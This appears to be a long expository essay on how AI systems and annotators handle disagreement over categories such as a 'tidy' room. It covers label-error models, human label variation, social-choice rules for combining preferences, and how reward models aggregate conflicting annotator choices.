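The models that Murthy and colleagues tested are now old and were small even then. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including recent ones from the major laboratories, to name one member of each of 96 categories. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of American students in an earlier study named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, and the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average, compared with 36% of people's.

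Parikh's results also suggest that preference training is not the main cause. In three families of open models with checkpoints from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, moved the models furthest towards the common answers. In the largest of these models, it raised the share of answers matching the most common one from 23% to 54%, and preference training added only four percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the models already tended to rank the common answer highest. After accounting for model size, Parikh found no clear trend across all newer releases. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while some recent Claude models became less so.

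A model that always names an oak when asked for a tree may still draw the boundary of "tree" correctly, just as people can picture different tidy rooms and accept the same ones as tidy. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) is closer to the housemates' problem because it used a rating scale. When models rated emotions from 1 to 6 while playing a persona from one cultural group, most effectively used no more than about three of the six points. But with Latin American personas, two model families matched or exceeded the variety in people's ratings of friendly feelings.

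Researchers disagree about how strong some of the other evidence is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises a well-known 2025 study for comparing models' similarity with a weak baseline and for lacking a matched human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people. Across 23 models and 13 languages, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Most pairs of different models were also more alike than pairs of people, though in Basque people's answers were more alike.

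*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found, based on a small number of checkpoints, that fine-tuning and preference training after the initial stage brought models' concepts closer to people's. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that such training made models worse at predicting human behaviour in almost every direct comparison. Both findings could be true if the training moves a model towards the most common human concept but makes it lose the less common ones, which would help a robot with the average user and hurt it with Ben.

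### The case for a default

Even so, a robot needs some default. Robots such as TidyBot can infer a person's preferences from a few example placements, but a new user hasn't given any. Many placements are also nearly universal. Hardly anyone keeps forks in the bathroom, and asking about every fork would bother users more than the mess does. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a useful fallback, as long as users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should stop once it learns that the user is vegan.

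Their experiments show that heavy training on one view can make that view harder to override. They fine-tuned three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, always favouring the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Most of these failures were on questions where the models also could not tell which answer belonged to which side, but the experiments do not establish that one problem caused the other.

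The damage was largely reversible. A little training in matching answers to views raised one model's success at following either side from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its default. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the original training one-sided, so the results do not show how often deployed assistants fail this way. But they suggest that developers should test both whether a robot's default pleases most people and whether the robot can follow Ben's instructions.

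A default can also apply to fewer objects. The answers Kant and colleagues collected show how many people chose each place, so a robot could put away only the objects that nine out of ten people would keep in the same place, and leave the fruit where it is until told otherwise.

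## When people label the same thing differently, is it error or a different boundary?

If nine people in ten keep forks in a kitchen drawer and the tenth puts them in the bathroom, the tenth has probably clicked on the wrong picture. But if nine keep bananas on the counter and the tenth puts them in the fridge, that answer may well be what the tenth person meant. Developers who train a robot on such answers need a way to tell a mistake from a different view. The older approach doesn't separate the two, because it assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators differ only in how reliably they find it.

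### One true label

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which estimates each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In the paper's example, five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

The method starts with a guess at every item's true label, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

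1. Treat the current labels as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each true class. This produces an error table for every annotator and an estimate of how common each class is.
2. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the formula for the second step. With J annotators, it is

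Pr(true class is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … × θ_Jₖ

where πₖ is the share of items in class k, and each θ is the probability that an annotator would give the answer they gave if the item really were in class k. The calculation stops when the labels and the tables no longer change.

### A consistent annotator with a 60% error rate

Suppose Ana, who calls a room tidy if at most two items are out, labels ten rooms with one to ten items out. Four other annotators, who all share Ben's limit of five, label the same rooms.

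| Items left out | Four annotators | Ana | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | tidy | tidy | tidy |
| 3–5 | tidy | untidy | tidy |
| 6–10 | untidy | untidy | untidy |

The majority vote labels five rooms tidy and five untidy. In the first step, the other four annotators therefore have no errors, while Ana has called three of the five tidy rooms untidy, an error rate of 60%. The second step changes no labels, so the method stops. It rates Ana as the only unreliable annotator, even though she applied her own limit perfectly.

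Ana's votes then count for less. Suppose that half of all rooms are tidy, that each of the other four annotators is now wrong 10% of the time, and that they split two against two on a new room. Their votes cancel out, leaving a 50% probability that the room is untidy. An "untidy" vote from an equally reliable fifth annotator would raise that to 90%. Ana's raises it only to 62.5%, because she also calls most tidy rooms untidy.

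The model favours the four annotators' labels because it is built on the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If Ana were right about the boundary, each of the others would have mislabelled three of the eight untidy rooms, an error rate of 37.5%. The chance that all four would independently mislabel the same room is about 2%. By this reasoning, one person is much more likely to be wrong. But the four agree because they share a boundary, and the model treats their agreement as evidence that the boundary is correct. If three annotators had shared Ana's boundary and two had shared Ben's, the same method would have rated Ben's side unreliable.

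The error table does contain a clue, because all of Ana's supposed errors go in one direction, and a careless person would usually make some in the other direction too. But someone who called three of the five tidy rooms untidy at random would have the same table, because the model has no data on how many items are in each room.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The paper's model estimated that the second reader wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of healthy men, compared with about 1% for the other two. It also estimated that this reader missed 36% of real cases, compared with about 24%, though the figures for missed cases are very uncertain. Walter and Irwig wrote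 that the second reader might be less accurate or might be using different diagnostic strategies, despite efforts to standardise what counted as abnormal.

They also point out that with four or more observers, the data are enough to test how well the model fits. This check is useful in general, but it wouldn't help Ana, because a model with one true boundary and one unreliable annotator reproduces the votes in the table exactly.

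The method can also give a label far too high a probability. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* re-examined the anaesthetists' ratings, which included three from the first anaesthetist for each patient. Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4, yet Dawid and Skene's estimates gave category 4 a probability of 100%. The paper attributes this to a lack of data, since the anaesthetists had agreed on category 4 for only one patient. Pullin and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each row of an annotator's error table with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. This makes extreme estimates less likely, but the model still allows only one true label per item.

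### Human label variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that it often makes no sense to assume that each item has one correct label. The assumption works for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, on which people mostly agree, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which she distinguishes from errors such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right.

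Plank divides existing methods into two groups. One group resolves the variation, by combining the labels into one, as Dawid and Skene do, or by discarding the items on which people disagree. Discarding them wastes data, and she cites research in which it made the trained model worse. The other group keeps the variation, for example by training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. The room with four items would then be 80% tidy and 20% untidy, instead of just tidy.

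A soft label keeps Ana's minority answer but doesn't explain it. The same 80% and 20% could come from five people who all share Ben's boundary and each click the wrong button a fifth of the time. The soft label also omits who gave each answer, so a robot trained on it could learn that some people object to four items without learning that Ana is one of them.

Plank accepts that some labels are errors and says that separating them from real variation is an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* argues more firmly for separating the two. It criticises the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because labelled data always contain some carelessness and confusion. How much of the disagreement is error should depend on the task. If two annotators count how often a name appears in a document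 and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs, and several answers can be right.

Developers can't solve the problem just by writing stricter instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that defined televised violence so exactly that its annotators agreed closely, but the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Annotators could also agree almost perfectly about tidy rooms if the instructions set a limit of five items, but their labels would then reflect the instructions and not what any annotator means by "tidy".

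### Using groups to separate carelessness from difference

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to account for both error and different boundaries. Their model is related to Dawid and Skene's, but allows an item to have a different true label for each group of annotators. Developers must first assign annotators to groups, for example by age or gender.

In the model, each annotator gives their own group's true label with probability θ. Otherwise they "spam", answering from a personal habit that ignores the item, such as usually clicking "tidy". Fitting the model means finding the group labels and values of θ that best explain all the answers. If others in Ana's group also call four-item rooms untidy, the best explanation is that the group has a stricter boundary and Ana is reliable. If they call those rooms tidy, she looks careless.

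Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew every true label. They created 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, each with their own rate of spamming. They then created 500 items with two possible labels. The two groups held opposite views on some items and agreed on the rest. Each item received only five labels. The researchers varied the share of divisive items from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%.

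Five older methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's, recovered the majority's views well but did worse on the minority's as the share of divisive items grew. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. It was less accurate on the minority's views than on the majority's, and its accuracy on the minority's fell by 4.22% on average as spamming rose from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG was also better at identifying careless annotators. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true label per item.

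This is close to a best case, because Ivey and colleagues generated the data according to the model's own assumptions. Everyone in a group shared one view of every item and deviated from it only when spamming. Even so, NUTMEG had trouble with small groups. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items get no label from the minority. In a second simulation, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's views with five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but needed more than 15 when it made up 10%.

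In a shared flat, the groups are even smaller. If Ana is alone in her group, there are no other answers to compare with hers, and the group's true labels can always match what she says. She will look equally reliable whether she is strict about tidiness or isn't looking at the pictures.

The results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, and grouped the annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. Reading through the offensiveness data, the researchers found that some annotators might object to an encouraging remark because it contains vulgar language, while others might excuse an unkind one because they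 take it as sarcasm. These look like differences in criteria, but they apparently did not follow the demographic groups.

*Who and What?* (2026) supports a similar view. It compared annotators' characteristics with their labels and found that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to certain items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. NUTMEG doesn't account for such individual differences, so if Ana is stricter than other women her age, grouping her with them will again make her look careless.

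### The line between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) makes a strong case that disagreement reflects different boundaries. The paper studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

The annotators disagreed about 950 posts, roughly half of the test set. On 405 of these, or 42.6%, they split between "hateful" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues say the disagreement is concentrated at this boundary, and think this is likely because people have different thresholds for hate.

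The evidence that disputes are concentrated is weaker than it sounds. In the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one person chose "normal", so most disputes were partly about whether the post was harmful at all. The statistical test that Muhumuza and colleagues cite instead compares how often annotators disagreed about posts in each class, which was 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful ones and 35.5% for normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle label, so some annotators can think an offensive post is hateful while others think it is harmless. Offensive posts could therefore well have the most disputes even if annotators were equally careless with every class.

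The highlighted words are better evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' selections by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. If one person highlights four words and another highlights three of those four, the overlap is 0.75. Pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive" had an average overlap of 0.586, and many pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These people had evidently read the post and noticed the same things in it.

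However, the highlights of pairs who chose the same label overlapped just as much, averaging 0.568. If a short post contains one slur, nearly everyone will highlight it, including someone who then picks a label without much thought. The overlap counts against the idea that annotators misread the posts, but it can't rule out a careless choice of label. It also doesn't show that annotators differ only in their thresholds. Two people could highlight the same slur while one asks how severe it is and the other asks whether it attacks a whole group.

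### What the models' accuracy can show

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which counted a post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" as 67% hateful and 33% offensive. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them to make a prediction.

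| Trained on | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, hateful/offensive splits | Confidence when wrong on these splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.648 |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 0.495 |

All three were much less accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't recover what the majority vote discards, and that developers need to change how they collect labels.

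The accuracy figures can't support this conclusion because they count the majority label as the right answer. When two people call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, a classifier that answers "offensive" is marked wrong, even though it agrees with the person whose view the study is meant to preserve. Plank had already complained that most new methods for learning from variation were still tested against a single label.

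Accuracy would also fall on disputed posts for a classifier that always gave the label most people would choose. Suppose that two thirds of all possible annotators would call each post hateful, the rest would call it offensive, and three annotators chosen at random label it. The classifier, which labels every post hateful, would be right on 89% of the posts where all three annotators agree, but would match the majority on only 67% of the posts where they split two to one. The gap is 22 points, the same as for the study's first classifier. The exact match is a coincidence, since real posts vary and have three possible labels, but the example shows that a gap of this size needn't mean that a classifier has failed. The gap also appears whether the annotators have different boundaries or are all guessing.

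Muhumuza and colleagues write that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, but the figure is 58% based on the first classifier's accuracy. Another 29% matched an annotator in the minority. The remaining 13% or so matched no annotator, and only those are wrong by every annotator's standard.

The third classifier is also a poor test of whether a system can learn individual boundaries. As Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, it blends the annotators together again by averaging its 106 outputs. A fairer test would compare each output with new labels from the annotator it represents. The classifier's low confidence on the posts it gets wrong could still be useful, because a moderation system could send such posts to a person, as Muhumuza and colleagues suggest. But averaging many outputs that disagree tends to lower confidence anyway.

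They also recommend replacing the labels with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement at the boundary. That may be optimistic. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites evidence that finer scales produce more variation than two-way labels. A moderator would also still have to decide which number is high enough to hide a post.

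Muhumuza and colleagues accept that when three annotators split two to one on a post, one of them may have misread it. But the dataset records who gave each label, and the 106 annotators in the third classifier had each labelled at least 50 training posts. If people have different thresholds for hate, the same annotators should repeatedly choose the stricter label. The study doesn't report whether they do.

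### Ask again

The simplest way to check whether an answer was a slip is to ask the question again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) chose 200 items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed, 50 from each of four language tasks. Sixteen people labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time.

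People contradicted themselves on about 26% of items and each other on about 33%. On these figures, people's own inconsistency could account for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between them, and lasting differences for the rest. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others was smaller for judging whether a text was offensive (74.4% against 68.3%) than for judging whether one sentence follows from another (72.6% against 58.6%), although most researchers regard offensiveness as the more subjective question.

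An annotator's confidence is a poor substitute for asking them again, because someone who is sure of an answer today can be just as sure of a different one in two weeks. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators doing the same kind of sentence task could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of responses.

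Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies of how the interval between the two questions affects consistency, and in both, people became less consistent as the interval grew. Marti and colleagues asked twice in one sitting, so they may have overestimated how stable their participants' answers were. But after a long interval, people may answer differently because they have really changed their minds.

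Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using the two kinds of agreement to classify individual items. If each person labels an item consistently but people disagree with each other, the item is subjective. If people are also inconsistent with themselves, it is ambiguous or difficult. The idea is sensible, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels had no significant relationship to the agreement scores. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, so their labels may have been unreliable. The scores for single items were also imprecise because there were only 16 annotators.

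Repeated ratings of pictures give a similar result. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators scored 60 images each for a second time. On average, an annotator's two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Rank correlation compares only the order in which people place the images, not how strict they are. If the gap is real, it suggests that people differ in their criteria and not just their thresholds, though five people are too few to be sure.

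### Compare reasons

Asking people to label the same items again won't reveal that someone misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time, but asking for their reasons might. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tested this in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained each label in writing. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

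The annotators rejected some of their own earlier reasons, which is good evidence that those labels were mistakes. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after the annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after their colleagues reviewed it, so some of the variation was real. A colleague's rejection is weaker evidence of error, since Ben might reject Ana's reason, "untidy because four things are out", only because he draws the boundary of "tidy" differently.

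Asking people for their reasons can also reveal differences between those who chose the same label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its dataset, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently. Ana and Ben may both call a room untidy, Ana because six things are out and Ben because the remote control is in the kitchen. A robot that sees only their labels will count this as agreement and may put away everything except the remote control.

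### Look for a pattern

A person's other answers can show whether a disputed answer is part of a consistent pattern. Ana calls every room with up to two items tidy and every room with more untidy. If she actually shared the others' limit of five, she must have called three of the five tidy rooms untidy by accident. The chance that those three slips would fall on the three fullest rooms is 1 in 10. If she had labelled two rooms at each number of items, with six slips among ten tidy rooms, the chance would be 1 in 210. A handful of rooms is therefore weak evidence of a different boundary, but twenty can be quite convincing.

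How far an answer is from the boundary also matters. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use distance to classify errors on ordered scales. A label one step from the reference answer counts as boundary ambiguity. A label two or more steps away counts as conceptual misidentification, which often means that the annotator has misunderstood the concept. This is a reasonable guide when people share a criterion. Strictness could explain why Ana calls a room with three items untidy, but not why she would call an empty room untidy and a cluttered one tidy.

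Ben would fail this test without making any mistakes, because his answers will look erratic to a robot that sorts the rooms by number of items. The robot can find his pattern only if it also considers where the items are. Until then, it can at least learn that his answers are stable by repeating its questions, even if it can't explain them.

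## What happens when a system averages its users' boundaries?

Suppose the robot has asked enough questions to be sure that Ana, Ben and Chloe have different limits. It still has only one living room to tidy, so it needs a single limit. The obvious solution is to average theirs, but there are several ways to do that, and they leave the room in different states.

### The mean, the median and the minimum

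Suppose the robot puts things away until it reaches its limit and then stops. The housemates' limits are 2, 5 and 11 items.

| Rule | Robot's limit | Who calls the room tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | Chloe |
| Median | 5 | Ben and Chloe |
| Minimum | 2 | Ana, Ben and Chloe |

The mean does worst because Chloe's high limit pulls it up. If she tolerated 23 items instead of 11, the mean would rise to 10, while the median would still be 5. At least half of the users always have limits at or above the median, so at least half will call the room tidy. The mean doesn't guarantee this, and Kee and colleagues used it to set their robot's cut-off at 0.85.

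The minimum satisfies everyone as long as nobody minds a room tidier than they need. But the robot has to work longer, and it may put away a book that Chloe meant to pick up again after dinner. The strictest person also sets the standard for everyone, so if a fourth housemate who wants nothing left out moves in, the limit drops to zero.

Now suppose that Chloe finds a bare room unwelcoming and wants at least 4 items left out. She accepts 4 to 11 items and Ana accepts 0 to 2, so no room suits all three. If all that matters is how many people accept the room, the robot can please two of them by leaving 2 items or 5, while leaving 3 would please only Ben. But if it also matters how far the room is from what each person accepts, 3 looks better. The room would then be one item outside Ana's range and one outside Chloe's, whereas with 2 or 4 items it would be two outside one of their ranges.

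### Who gains by exaggerating?

If the system uses the mean, the housemates have a reason to lie. Suppose that 2, 5 and 11 are the numbers of items that Ana, Ben and Chloe like best, rather than their limits, and that each likes the room less as the number of items moves further from their favorite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If everyone answers honestly, the mean is 6. If Chloe says 26 instead of 11, the mean becomes 11, the number she likes best.

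Ana and Ben can respond by lowering their own answers, but only to 0, so the developer effectively settles the dispute by choosing the highest answer the robot accepts. If the maximum is 20, the three end up answering 0, 0 and 20, for a mean of about 6.7, and none of them can do better by changing their answer. If the maximum is 50, Chloe can get her 11 items even if Ana and Ben both answer 0.

The median removes this incentive. Ben already gets his favourite number, 5. Ana can change the result only by naming a number above 5, which would move it further from the 2 she wants, and Chloe can change it only by naming a number below 5. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing this, in 1948. Black also showed that the median would win a majority vote against any other number. Here, Ben and Chloe prefer 5 to anything lower,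 and Ana and Ben prefer it to anything higher.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes every rule of this kind. A rule that asks people only for their favourite number, treats everyone alike, never rewards a lie, and never picks a number when another would suit someone better and nobody worse must take the median of people's answers and some fixed extra numbers, known as phantom votes. For three housemates there are two phantoms. If both are 0, the robot takes the median of 0, 0, 2, 5 and 11, which is 2, the lowest answer. The minimum therefore belongs to this family too, but the mean does not.

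*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version that spreads the phantoms evenly along the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20, they are at about 6.7 and 13.3, and the median of all five numbers is 6.7. The mean gave the same result after everyone had exaggerated, but with this rule the housemates reach it by telling the truth. The rule is also proportional. If one housemate wants 20 items and the other two want none, the result is a third of the way up the scale, whereas the ordinary median would be 0.

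### Halfway between two good places

These rules work only when anything between two acceptable answers is at least usable. This is true of numbers of items but usually not of places. If Ana keeps the keys on a hook by the front door and Ben keeps them in a bowl in the kitchen, the midpoint may be on the hall floor.

The median can fail in the same way. Suppose the hook is at (0, 3), the bowl at (3, 0) and Chloe's drawer at (5, 5) on a floor plan marked in metres. Taking the median of each coordinate puts the keys at (3, 3), where nobody wants them.

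A robot could average the weights people give their criteria instead of averaging their chosen places. In the earlier mug example, one of Fashae and colleagues' participants preferred the kettle and another the cupboard. If the robot averages their weights, the kettle scores 0.37 and the cupboard 0.34, so the mugs go exactly where the first participant wants them rather than somewhere in between. This happens because the first participant's preference was stronger on this scale.

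### The parts and the whole

Suppose the housemates agree that a room is tidy if its surfaces are clear and everyone can find their things. They may still disagree about whether this room meets each condition.

| | Surfaces clear? | Everything findable? | Tidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. List and Pettit call this the "doctrinal paradox" or "discursive dilemma" in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004). They had proved two years earlier that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group answers from consistent individual answers if it gives everyone equal weight and decides each question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question.

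The robot can avoid contradicting itself by asking only about the parts or only about the whole. If it asks about the parts, it stops tidying. If it asks about the whole, it carries on but has no way to choose what to do next, because most of the housemates are happy with the surfaces and most can find their things.

Asking only about the parts also gives Ben a reason to lie. He thinks the room is untidy, so he might say the surfaces aren't clear either. That would change the majority's answer about the surfaces and keep the robot working, though clearing them may not help him find anything.

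The housemates share a definition of "tidy" and differ only in how strict they are about each part. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the paradox disappears if people can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If Ana were stricter than Ben about both parts, and Ben stricter than Chloe, they could line up this way. Ben would be in the middle, so the majority would always agree with him, and his answers are consistent. In the table, Ben is the strictest about finding things and Chloe is the strictest about surfaces, so they can't line up this way.

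### Sorting objects by vote

The housemates could vote on each object instead. Suppose a candle, a newspaper and a chess set are on the coffee table. Ana thinks the candle and newspaper are clutter, Ben the candle and chess set, and Chloe the newspaper and chess set. Each object gets two votes out of three, so the robot puts everything away, although each housemate wanted to keep one object on the table.

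Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, studied this problem for groups, such as a nation or a religious community, whose members disagree about who belongs. Their theorem also applies to the coffee table. Suppose everyone agrees that at least one object is clutter and at least one is not, so the combined list of clutter must also include at least one object and leave at least one out. Suppose the rule for combining users' lists must also follow any unanimous view about an object, and must decide each object using only the votes about that object. The only rule that meets all these conditions is dictatorship, in which one particular person's list always wins.

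Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, proved that the result also holds for three or more categories, such as shelf, drawer and cellar, if every category must contain something. *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, by Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, shows that dictatorship is essentially the only option even if the rule can ignore unanimous views, as long as some combination of votes can put any object in any category. Filmus, in *Classification aggregation*, obtained similar results when the outcome only has to fill every category with some probability.

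These theorems still leave the robot some usable rules. If nobody minds an empty table, the robot can take a majority vote on each object. If the housemates want something left out, it can consider the objects together. Kasher and Rubinstein describe a rule that selects whatever has the most votes, with a fixed fallback if everything ties. This rule breaks the condition that votes about one object mustn't affect another, but a tidying robot has little reason to observe that condition, since a candle may look fine on a bare table but not among ten other things. Kasher and Rubinstein say that such theorems don't support dictatorship. Anyone who dislikes the dictatorial conclusion can use the theorems to find an assumption to reject.

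The coffee-table problem also arises only when the housemates use different criteria. If they all ranked the three objects in the same order and differed only in how many they would put away, the majority would choose the list of the person in the middle.

Kasher and Rubinstein also present a theorem about which things belong together. Suppose Ana would keep a mug, a teapot and a vase on one shelf, Ben would move the vase elsewhere, and Chloe would move the mug. A majority wants the mug with the teapot, and a majority wants the teapot with the vase, but only Ana wants the mug with the vase. No arrangement can follow the majority on all three pairs. Under the theorem, a rule that decides each pair separately and respects unanimous agreement that two objects belong together must give a fixed set of people a veto, so that two objects share a shelf only if everyone in that set agrees. If all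 three housemates have a veto, the mug, the teapot and the vase each end up alone.

### How a reward model combines disagreements

Reward models, which learn from annotators' choices between pairs of answers, also combine people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which rule these models follow when the data leave out something that affects the choices, such as who is choosing.

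Suppose a developer asks many people to compare three ways of tidying a living room, and every pair comes up equally often.

| Way of tidying | Ranking by 60% of people | Ranking by 40% of people | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything in cupboards | first | last | 60% |
| B: everything on open shelves | second | first | 70% |
| C: everything where people use it | last | second | 20% |

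The reward model will rank B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual training method ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning a comparison.

This happens because, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, training adjusts the scores until each option's total predicted wins against all opponents match its actual total. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options by total wins. But the prediction for a particular pair can be badly wrong. In this example, the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

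There is a good case for choosing B. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. If a first choice is worth 2 points to a person, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, B is worth 1.4 points on average and A 1.2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement.

However, the 60% may dislike open shelves almost as much as things lying about. If B is worth only 0.2 points to them, its average falls to 0.92 and A becomes the better choice. Both cases produce the same rankings, so the reward model can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from such comparisons alone. They also proved that the Borda count gives the right order if people's views vary around the average in the same way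 for every option. That condition fails when one option is much more divisive than the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. A rule that considered how much each person cares would probably keep the information, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous too.

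The main objection to choosing B is that it overrides a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case, in which red wins as a group's favourite colour although three of its five members prefer blue, and calls the result counterintuitive. This objection is not decisive, because the majority may have only a mild preference.

It does have more force when combined with the practical problem that the winner depends on which options the developer happened to include. Nobody ranks C first, but if the developer leaves it out, A beats B by 60% to 40%.

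The Borda count also rewards lying. If just over a third of the people who prefer A pretend that B is their last choice, A wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who have to live with the robot might.

Carelessness can actually help. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that people choose somewhat at random but are more likely to pick an option the more strongly they prefer it, so their inconsistency reveals how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best option's average benefit is then at most

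((β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. The limit is about 1.2 when β is 1, but 25 when β is 10. The more reliably people choose their favourite, the less their choices show about the strength of their preferences.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that developers can respect majorities by reweighting the comparisons in training. But sometimes most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so every ranking overrides some majority. The same paper cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result can't hold for every kind of preference, because an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle. *Beyond RLHF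 and NLHF* (2025) argues that when no option beats all the others, a system that always picks the Borda winner hides the lack of consensus. It proposes a method that instead reflects each group's share of the population.

### Lessons from choosing films and restaurants

Group recommender systems suggest a film or restaurant for several people. They often use ratings, so they can partly account for how much each person cares. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff (2004) compares rules for combining ratings, using three imaginary television viewers who rate video clips from 1 to 10. Three of the clips show how the main rules differ.

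| Clip | Ratings | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1, 10 | 7.0 | 1 | 10 |
| E | 10, 7, 9 | 8.7 | 7 | 10 |
| F | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 9 |

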